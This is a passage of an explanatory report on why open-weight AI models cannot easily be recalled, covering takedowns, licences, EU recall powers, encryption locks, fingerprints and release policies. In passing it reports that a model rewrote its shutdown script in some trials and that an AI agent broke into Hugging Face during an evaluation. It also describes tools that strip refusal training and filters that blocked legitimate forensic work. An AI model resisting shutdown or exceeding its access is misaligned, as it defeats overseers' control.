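Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. μ sets when the growth happens, σ sets how spread out it is, and λ sets its size. The total levels off at e^λ − 1 as t increases, so under this equation people eventually stop making derivatives of every model. The equation fitted most models reasonably well but did not fit sudden surges. Its forecasts could also be badly wrong. Bhandari and colleagues predicted from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put the total at 24.8 million in May 2026, sixteen months after the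 model's release.

A host can go on distributing a model in large numbers after most users have moved on. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's Llama models had 37% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in January 2025. By August their recorded share was zero, although the figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Between September 2025 and March 2026, people and programs downloaded Llama models from Hugging Face another 152 million times. Many of these downloads probably came from automated tests and old software that nobody had updated.

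The best evidence about individual copies comes from people who accidentally left them visible online. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find computers that ran Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, and accepted connections from anyone. They found 152,137 internet addresses. Half were visible on five days or fewer, and about 6% of the visible addresses disappeared each day while a similar number of new ones appeared. But Llama 3 and Mistral, two of the most common models, were found on 360 of the 362 days with data.

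An address that drops out of the scan doesn't necessarily mean the file was deleted, since the owner may have closed the connection or moved the computer to a new address. The new computers also didn't necessarily get their models from the old ones. Ollama can fetch models from its own online library, so some of this turnover reflects supply from a host (E in the equation) rather than copying between holders. The study does show that a popular model can be continuously present even though most of the machines offering it come and go within days.

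These findings suggest that b is high soon after a model's release and falls as newer models appear. A popular model would then gain many holders in its first year or two and lose them over a long period. This would be closer to the example of 10,000 holders than to the example of a population that grows forever.

### Weights and pirated software

Scattered private copies of model weights, like those of pirated software, do not depend on the original source. This is the main similarity, but the comparison with piracy is otherwise misleading because some differences make weights more durable than pirated software and others make them less so.

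Large weights are harder to share because they take longer to send. The files in the simulations of Kaune and colleagues were between 3 and 1,500 megabytes, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about 500 times as large as the biggest of them. Sending one full copy of it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes three and a half days, compared with ten minutes for a 1,500-megabyte file. Few people will leave a computer running for days to help a stranger, so the largest models depend more on institutions and enthusiasts. Size matters less for small and compressed models, which many people can store and share without noticing the disk space or bandwidth they use.

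Menasche and colleagues observe that people who seed pirated material often disappear quickly. Most open weights, however, are lawful to keep, so a university or company can archive an open model without hiding it. Lawful publication also explains some of the low seeder counts on Pirate Face, because someone who can download a model quickly from Hugging Face doesn't need a torrent. Those counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people have the files. A leaked model is more like pirated software, since its holders may have legal reasons to keep quiet.

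Software companies often build a licence check into their programs, and someone has to disable it before unauthorised copies will work. A file of weights contains no such check and works as soon as compatible software loads it. The closest equivalent is the training that makes a model refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can run and copy the model without removing that training.

Language models also go out of date faster than most software. A drawing program may still do everything its owner wants after ten years, but a language model loses much of its appeal once a better one is available for free. People who have copies of the old model then have a reason to delete them to free up disk space.

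Derivatives make it harder to say when a model has died out. An obscure fine-tuned model may have only a few holders, and all of them could delete it within a year or two. But if the popular model it was built from survives, along with the training data or a description of the method, somebody else could make a substitute that does nearly everything the deleted model did.

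## What happens when someone tries to recall weights

If nobody interferes, a popular model may take decades to disappear. A developer that wants its weights gone sooner can ask hosts to delete them, take legal action against the people who have them, or build some control into the file before anyone receives it.

As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, a developer loses control over each copy that somebody downloads. The developer may still have some influence over a copy on a public host, but almost none over one on a stranger's drive.

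### Removal by hosts

A host can delete a file from its own servers in minutes. Bengio and colleagues point out that deletion hinders casual users but not people who already have a copy. Events in 2026 suggest that hosts often do much less than they could.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Somebody had altered the model to rarely refuse requests and advertised it for "offensive cyber" use. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site. Other people were also offering models for cyberattacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

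Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or write malicious code. But a model that no longer refuses requests is not necessarily designed for any of this, and people also want such models for harmless purposes. If Hugging Face acted because of the model's name, an uploader could keep identical weights online under a blander name.

The number of altered models also makes case-by-case review difficult. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labelled as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 822, or about 27 a day, in April 2026. ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the threat, and automated requests probably inflate the download figure, as they do for other models on the site, but these are weaker reasons to doubt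 the growth in new models.

Giving a host the exact addresses does not guarantee removal either. The news site Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model named in its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which covered tools for making sexual images of real people. Hugging Face could have deleted all of these public files from its servers, but it removed only some of them and did not ban the prolific uploaders the article discussed.

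Partial removal can still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. After a takedown, people have to do that work themselves, and some of them won't.

### Meta's notice to Heretic

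In May 2026, a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Project. The project publishes Heretic, a program that removes a model's trained refusals, along with models altered using it. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement, reports that the project removed all derivatives of Meta's Llama models from the repositories it controlled. The statement called this "recanting" and promised that AI would stay in the hands of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon relays the promise as a commitment, but it is surely sarcastic.

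The Heretic project did not publish Meta's full legal claims. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests the claims probably concerned the Llama licence, which restricts some uses of the weights.

Meta got what it could reasonably expect from the one party it wrote to. The project's compliance did not affect Llama derivatives that other people had already downloaded or made themselves. Heretic also remained available, so anyone with the program and the original Llama weights could make new derivatives to replace the deleted ones.

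In its statement, the Heretic Project also announced a mirror of the program in Germany and work on keeping its models available without relying on any single company. In a public post grading its own infrastructure, the project gave access to its models the worst mark. Almost all of them were on Hugging Face, though a few people had copied some to ModelScope in China. The program was easier to protect because each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes. The project put these releases on IPFS, a network in which users' computers store and share files, and asked volunteers to keep copies.

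One person replied that if GitHub removed the project, all of its forks on GitHub would go too. GitHub had removed llama-dl's 403 linked repositories this way in 2023. The Heretic Project was preparing for the kind of takedown that had worked before, so a second notice would probably achieve less than the first.

### What shutdowns do to use

Nobody seems to have measured how much a takedown reduces the use of a model, but economists have measured the effect of closing pirate film sites. In June 2011, German police shut down kino.to, the country's most popular site for streaming pirated films. In *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2015) used individuals' browsing records to study the effect. Over the following four weeks, kino.to's users cut their use of pirate sites by about 30%, while their use of licensed sites rose by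 only 2.5%. Several smaller pirate sites soon replaced kino.to and piracy recovered, so another police operation would have had to close more sites to achieve the same effect.

Broader action worked better in the United Kingdom, where courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) found in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase legal viewing, because its users went to other pirate sites. Blocking 53 sites at once in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12%.

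Hugging Face dominates the distribution of open models much as kino.to dominated German film streaming, so removing a model there would probably cut its downloads sharply at first. Whether the cut lasted would depend on how many other hosts acted at the same time. Hugging Face and ModelScope are in different countries, which makes it harder to coordinate a removal.

After a takedown, a person who wants a particular film may keep looking for it, but a person who wants help writing code will usually accept another model. A takedown can therefore reduce the use of one model more easily than it can reduce the use of a capability that several models share.

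### Licences, copyright and secrecy

A host can delete a file because it controls the server, but to make a private holder delete a copy, a developer needs a legal claim against that person.

A licence can give a developer legal grounds to demand deletion from people who have accepted its terms. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, the Llama 3 licence lets Meta end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete the weights and any derivatives immediately. The site cautions that courts in different countries might not enforce this in the same way. Many holders may never have agreed to the licence, because they got the model from a friend or from a copy uploaded without the terms. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that restrictions on an original model are often lost when people upload derivatives.

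Copyright would solve this problem for the developer because it binds even people who never agreed to a license, but whether it covers weights is undecided. If a court decided that it does not, a developer could sue a licensee for breach of contract but might have no claim against people further down the chain of copying.

Some developers give up most of these claims at release. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a permissive licence with no clause that lets the developer end the agreement and require deletion. DeepSeek could later ask people to delete a model, but anyone who had complied with the licence could refuse.

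After a leak, a developer might use trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner has kept confidential. The industry body responsible for DVD encryption tried this after programmers published DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption, in 1999. It sued people who had posted the program, but by 2004 so many people had copies that a California appeals court refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the information had probably stopped being secret. Under this approach, a developer's claim weakens as leaked weights spread.

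Even a successful claim only produces an order to a particular person. Meta's 2023 notice to GitHub had the same limit, since GitHub could comply in full without retrieving any copies of LLaMA.

### A recall order under the EU AI Act

A regulator can seek a recall without owning a copyright. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk instead. If a provider does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

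The Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines a recall as any measure aiming to get the system back to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions concern AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, so it is uncertain how they apply to a file of weights. If they do apply, a provider might be able to carry out a lawful recall that left most copies working, because a recall is defined by its aim. The definition of a recall also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it may not cover a hobbyist's copy.

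If the Commission asked a provider to recall a popular open-weight model, the provider could delete its own repositories and ask hosts to do the same. It could also write to its known customers, end any licences it was entitled to end, and publish a warning. European companies would probably stop using the model, because they have legal departments and want to protect their reputations. But the provider would have no list of the other holders, many of whom would be outside the EU, and no right to search their computers.

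Derivatives would complicate a recall further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that, under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, someone who changes a model significantly enough can become the provider of the new version. The Commission might then have to deal with each new provider separately. Article 93 is much more effective when a model has never left its developer's servers, because the developer can comply by switching it off.

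### If 99% of holders comply

Suppose that a recall goes far better than anyone has reason to expect. An authority finds all 1,000 holders of a model, each of whom has one copy, and each deletes it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that every copy disappears is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The expected number of surviving copies is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and there is a 97% chance that at least five survive. For an even chance of a complete recall, each holder would have to comply with probability 0.9993. For a 95% chance, the figure is 0.99995.

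Holders do not really decide independently, which can raise or lower a recall's chance of success. If one host held all 1,000 copies and had a 99% chance of complying, the recall would have a 99% chance of success. If 990 holders were certain to comply and ten were certain to refuse, it would have no chance, even though average compliance would also be 99%. The second case is probably more realistic for a model that some people badly want, because the people most determined to use it are the least likely to delete it.

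An incomplete recall can still improve the odds that a model eventually dies out. Take the earlier example in which the copies descended from any one holder have an 80% chance of all disappearing in the end. With 1,000 holders and no recall, the chance that every line disappears is effectively zero. After the recall, an original holder's line ends either because the holder complied or because the holder refused and the line later died out anyway, which has a combined probability of

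0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998

The chance that all 1,000 lines end is 0.998^1000, or about 14%, assuming the survivors behave as before. The chance would be higher if the recall frightened them into sharing less, and lower if it angered them into sharing more. The Heretic Project's response suggests that the second reaction is a real possibility.

### Locks that could disable a copy

A developer would not need anyone's cooperation if it could make copies stop working. The simplest idea is an expiry date. The program that runs the model could refuse to start after a certain day, or it could require approval from the developer's server each time. But the check would be in the program, not the weights, so the holder could switch to a program without it. Training the model itself to stop answering after a certain date would not help much, because a model on a private computer gets the date only from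 the holder's software, and the holder can train the model further to remove the behaviour.

Encryption is a more serious proposal because the weights would be useless without a key. The developer would publish them encrypted. Before running them, a processor would have to prove to a key server that it was an approved device running approved software. The server would then send the key to a protected part of the chip, which would decrypt the weights without letting the chip's owner see them. To recall the model, the developer would stop issuing keys and require the chips to erase the ones they had. People could still copy the file, but new copies would not run.

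The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers such methods promising, but says that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model. Even thoroughly tested methods would not be completely secure, because the processor has to unscramble the weights to calculate with them, and anyone who extracts them at that point has an ordinary file that needs no key. If 1,000 people had approved machines and each had a 0.1% chance a year of extracting the weights, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did so within the first year. That person could then publish a copy that the developer could not disable.

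Encryption also has to be in place from the start, so it cannot help with models whose weights are already public. It removes much of what people value in open weights, since users who cannot read the weights cannot freely study or change them. The developer would be offering something closer to a hosted model that runs on the customer's computer.

### Fingerprints that only trace a copy

A fingerprint helps somebody recognise a model but does not stop it from working. The developer can put a faint pattern into the weights, or train the model to give an unusual response to a secret question. Researchers are also developing ways to tell whether one model descends from another by comparing the two, which may work even if the developer did not plan for it.

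A host could use a fingerprint to find altered copies of a model it had agreed to remove. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because any change to the file changes the hash. A fingerprint has to remain detectable after the model is altered, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an open problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that people can defeat current fingerprinting methods with some effort, but that these methods make anonymous misuse harder.

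If each approved user receives a copy with a slightly different fingerprint, the fingerprint can also identify a leaker, as the watermark in the leaked Mistral model might have done. The prospect of being caught may discourage the next leak. Both uses require someone to see the file or query the model, so a fingerprint doesn't help with a copy kept on a disconnected drive.

In November 2025, an update in the series *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature. Among the methods relevant to recall, those for tracing models are more developed than those for disabling them.

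### Control before release

Because developers can do so little once weights are public, some now focus on the decision to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance group, wrote with Z.AI in November 2026, sorts models into three zones before release. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after hostile users had altered it. In the yellow zone they should restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses" rather than withdrawal, because the release cannot be reversed.

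The framework also recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. A company can control who uses a closed model, but anyone can use a public file. One skilled team can also alter an open model and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. A developer therefore has to judge the model by what the most capable holder could turn it into.

One way to prepare for this is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The framework calls this one of the most durable defences, since a holder cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But a holder can supply the missing information later, for instance by connecting the model to a collection of documents.

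Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework, which Z.AI helped to write, presents this as a good example. Staging gave Z.AI time to look for problems while it could still decide not to publish the weights, but it did not prevent the altered versions that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face that autumn.

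On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company now gives separate approvals for running a model on its servers and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying itself. The Concordia framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

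A model's level in each area determines what DeepSeek must do before publishing it:

| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", mitigation, tests without guardrails, approval by the ethics committee |
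| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, with a recorded safety margin below the red lines |

The tests without guardrails matter because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with a download. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of trials without such filters and in 12% with them. The first figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the weights. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release and considers publishing in stages.

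Under the policy, DeepSeek has much less to do once the weights are out. 程 reports that the company will follow news and research about its released models and receive complaints through its published contact channels, which may help it make a better decision about the next model.

How strict the policy is will depend on people inside DeepSeek. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says it will keep the people who evaluate safety independent of those who manage releases. But ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Outsiders may therefore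 be unable to tell whether a margin was large or was accepted because it suited the company.

It makes sense to treat a model as less risky if people can already download a stronger one that nobody can recall. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss-120b found that other leading open models performed about as well on questions about the practical side of biological work. On that measure, the release seemed to add little. But every release that goes beyond the existing models raises the baseline for the next decision. A model that DeepSeek would have classed as L2 in January could become L1 by June just because another company had published a stronger one. A developer using this rule could end up following its least cautious competitor.

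DeepSeek's policy partly allows for this by requiring its evaluators to record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *MAIAM* would avoid the moving baseline by keeping the most capable tier of models off public download and allowing open release only for the two tiers below. Somebody would have to decide where the top tier begins and persuade every leading developer to respect the boundary, because if even one published a top-tier model, its weights could not be recalled.

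## Does a permanent file mean a permanent harm?

A model that cannot be taken back still does nothing while its weights sit on a drive. To do harm with it, a holder needs processors with enough memory, money to rent or power them, and the skill to turn the model's output into something dangerous. These obstacles and the defences of potential targets change over time, so the harm can fade or grow while the file survives.

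### The cost of running two models

The torrent site Pirate Face lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 765 gigabytes, but the download is smaller, at about 511 gigabytes according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the program vLLM. The model's 763 billion parameters would take up roughly the listed size at one byte each, but DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte.

The guide recommends 614 gigabytes of memory on the processors, which leaves some to spare. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 cards has enough, as do four of the newer B300s. In October 2026 a B300 cost $5.84 an hour to rent, or $23.36 for four, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash GPU Requirements*, a price guide from Spheron, which rents out processors. A holder can save money by moving a large lookup table, which makes up more than a third of the data, into the computer's ordinary memory. vLLM then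 needs only two B300s, which cost $11.68 an hour, or about $8,500 for a month of continuous use.

Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, is about a tenth of the size. The full model takes up 55 or 56 gigabytes, still too much for one gaming card, so many people use compressed versions. Migdał, in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested several of these on graduate-level science questions, instruction following, and 89 programming tasks. A 17-gigabyte version did about as well as the full model on all three. A 10.7-gigabyte version was slightly worse at science and noticeably worse at programming. A 6.2-gigabyte version did no better than random guessing on the science questions.

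The 12-gigabyte version on Pirate Face falls between the two that worked. Someone else made it by a different method, so Migdał's results are only a rough guide to its quality.

The 17-gigabyte version runs on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A used RTX 3090, an older card of this kind, cost about $1,343 in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The same money would pay for less than five days of the cheaper DeepSeek setup.

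| Model | Size | Hardware that can run it | Cost in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 511 GB | Four B300 cards | $23.36 an hour to rent |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly in ordinary memory | 511 GB | Two B300 cards | $11.68 an hour to rent |
| Qwen3.8-27B, full | 55 GB | Three used RTX 3090 cards | About $4,000 to buy |
| Qwen3.8-27B, compressed | 17 GB | One used RTX 3090 card | About $1,340 to buy |
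| Qwen3.8-27B, compressed further | 12 GB | The same card, with more room for long inputs | About $1,340 to buy |

The prices for the gaming cards don't include the rest of the computer. Electricity adds little to the cost. An RTX 3090 draws up to 350 watts, so running it continuously for a month uses up to about 255 kilowatt-hours, which costs $46 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Running either model takes little skill, because vLLM's guide gives the exact commands and simpler programs exist for small models. Misusing one can take a lot more, since somebody who gets a model to write ransomware still has to get it into a victim's network and collect the money without being caught. Hardware and skill can also substitute for each other, because a more capable model can do more of the work its user doesn't know how to do.

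### How the hardware barrier erodes

The price of getting a given quality of answer from AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimated that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and attributed the decline to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and market forces.

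These estimates follow the price of a score, and the cheapest model that reaches it keeps changing. Someone who keeps running the same old file gains much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the cost of running a fixed file fell at that rate, it would be

C(t) = C₀/1.49^t

after t years. After two years, the four-card DeepSeek setup would cost $10.50 an hour instead of $23.36. Over the same two years, a 13-fold annual decline would divide the price of matching DeepSeek's scores by 169. Better software would speed up the first trend somewhat, and rental prices also depend on demand, but the gap between the two is enormous.

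Small models have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares two models from April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 47 on an index of general ability, and Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with less than a tenth as many parameters. The larger model fits on a high-end laptop only because an outside programmer compressed it to 80.8 gigabytes, while the smaller one needs about 15 gigabytes.

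In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. This is still its latest figure for consumer cards. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical work may be longer. Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that one such card would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models, so his forecast implies a practical lag of well over a year.

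People who can afford data-centre hardware don't have to wait as long. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have averaged four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's measure of general ability. They were six to seven months behind in hacking in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Most people can't run a powerful model for a year or two because of the hardware it needs. By the time the old file is cheap to run, a newer and smaller model can probably do the same work for less. Even if every copy of the old file were then recalled, people could still use the newer model for that work.

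### What can make an old file less harmful

People, including those with bad intentions, move from old models to newer ones. Somebody planning a cyberattack in 2026 has no reason to use the original LLaMA. Some models may never have been good enough to be very dangerous. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made closed models profitable. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration for a model with millions of downloads, but the newer models are more useful, for crime as well as business.

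Once better models are available, an old file matters less, but no one is safer, because an attacker who switches to a better model becomes more dangerous. Recalling the old file would then prevent less harm, though the total harm from AI can keep rising.

Better defences, such as fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit, can reduce the total harm, but users remain exposed until they install the fixes. In an October 2026 report listed in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases. The code for the fixes was public, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but Mozilla could make this use of it less valuable by getting fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

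How long a surviving file stays dangerous depends heavily on what the model is good at. An old model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous until people had vaccines, treatments, or controls on the materials, and each of these takes far longer than updating software such as a browser.

So far there is little sign of widespread harm to ordinary people from AI-assisted hacking. Polls in June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched its closed model Claude Fable 5. This offers only limited reassurance, because the polls were three months apart, covered individuals rather than companies, and could easily miss a small number of very damaging attacks.

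Companies can also refuse to serve a model. Most people who use a large open-weight model never download it but pay a company to run it, which is usually much cheaper than renting processors themselves. If all such companies refused to offer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its remaining users would have to rent or buy the hardware in the table. Cloud companies could also refuse to rent to them, but they might have to inspect what their customers were running, and many customers would object to that.

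Refusals by hosts and cloud providers would hardly affect Qwen3.8-27B, because people can run it at home. Pressure on these companies therefore works best on the largest models, and it will work less well as models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card gain the same abilities.

### American measures against Chinese models

Between July and October 2026, US officials and lawmakers considered ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Several of the best open models came from Chinese companies, and American companies used them widely.

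In July, Axios reported that officials had considered limiting American companies' use of these models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026). Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the leading closed labs wanted the government to get rid of their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

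The administration also set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it appeared to leave out open-weight ones. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

In October the attention moved to government purchasing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by the middle of the month:

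- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from their systems and could not buy software that relied on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would tell the Defense Department to prohibit the purchase and use of models associated with a list of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM. It would also cover derivatives that people make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging those models, or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

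By 15 October, the government had not added Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Some people had also expected it to do this in response to alleged distillation of American models. Chinese open-weight models remained legal for ordinary commercial use.

All these measures act on lawful users and leave the copies where they are. A defence contractor might delete Qwen to protect its sales to the Pentagon, but someone using Qwen for fraud has no government contract to lose. The proposals could still help if the worry is that a Chinese model might behave badly inside government systems, because removing it would remove that risk. They may also affect more companies than their wording requires. Zhou expects some companies in regulated industries to avoid Chinese models as a precaution.

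The clause on derivatives would be hard to enforce against a careless or dishonest supplier, because methods for tracing a model's ancestry are still unreliable. Honest contractors would have to find out where their models came from, which might be the clause's main practical effect.

American companies were meanwhile trying to limit what future open models could learn from theirs. In October, Anthropic reported that its new defences against distillation had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. If that holds up, it may slow the improvement of the next Chinese models, but it won't affect the models people have already downloaded.

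### What can make it more harmful

A developer cannot make people update the weights they hold, so a flaw that researchers find after release remains in existing copies even if the developer publishes a better version. DeepSeek released improved weights for V4.1-Flash on 17 October 2026, about five weeks after the original. The new weights do considerably better on programming tests and run with the same commands, so switching is easy. The September weights are still available, and vLLM recommends them to users who want to reproduce earlier results.

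Whether holders install a fix depends on who suffers from the flaw. If a model writes insecure code or leaks its users' data, most users will want the new version. But if certain wordings get the model to give dangerous instructions, the people exploiting that flaw will prefer the old version. The update then reaches the users who were least likely to cause trouble. Open-source software has the same problem to some extent, since an attacker can keep an old hacking tool while it works, but most flaws in ordinary software put its own users at risk.

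Holders can also create new flaws by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The original developer may never learn that the modified version exists.

New software can get better results from an old model file. Migdał found that the same Qwen weights scored very differently on science questions at different effort settings, which change how long the model reasons before it answers. Connecting an old model to a newer agent program can also let it search the web, run commands and check its own work. Buytaert stresses that a model only produces outputs, and that the people who build the agent program decide what the program can do with those outputs. Testing a model before release can't fully cover what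 it could do with programs written later.

The original LLaMA can read only short inputs and makes many mistakes, and a better agent program would mostly make it faster without fixing those mistakes. Better software matters more for a model that is already good enough to carry out long tasks. This is one reason to be more careful about releasing GLM-5.3 in 2026 than people needed to be about LLaMA in 2023.

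### GLM-5.2 as a defensive tool

Hugging Face benefited from an open-weight model in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems during what OpenAI (2026) later described as one of its own model evaluations. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through their companies' paid services, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The services' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

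The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to work out the timeline, identify which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it had to leave Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

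This is a strong example of the value of open weights. Z.AI could not see what Hugging Face was doing with GLM-5.2, block the work or withdraw the model halfway through, so Hugging Face could rely on its copy in an emergency. These same features worry critics, because nobody can take a copy away from a criminal either.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after trying American ones. Sacks concluded that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Their providers could, for example, give verified security teams access without the usual filters. This would solve much of Hugging Face's problem, but defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another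 company and get approval before an attack happened.

Hugging Face also has unusually good hardware and staff. A small business that suffers a similar attack may have neither the processors to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 nor anyone who knows how to use it for an investigation. As hardware becomes less of a barrier, more defenders will be able to do what Hugging Face did, but more attackers will gain the same tools at about the same time.

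### Who should have to prove what

A release can bring both large benefits and permanent risks. When nobody is sure which will be greater, people disagree about who has to supply the evidence.

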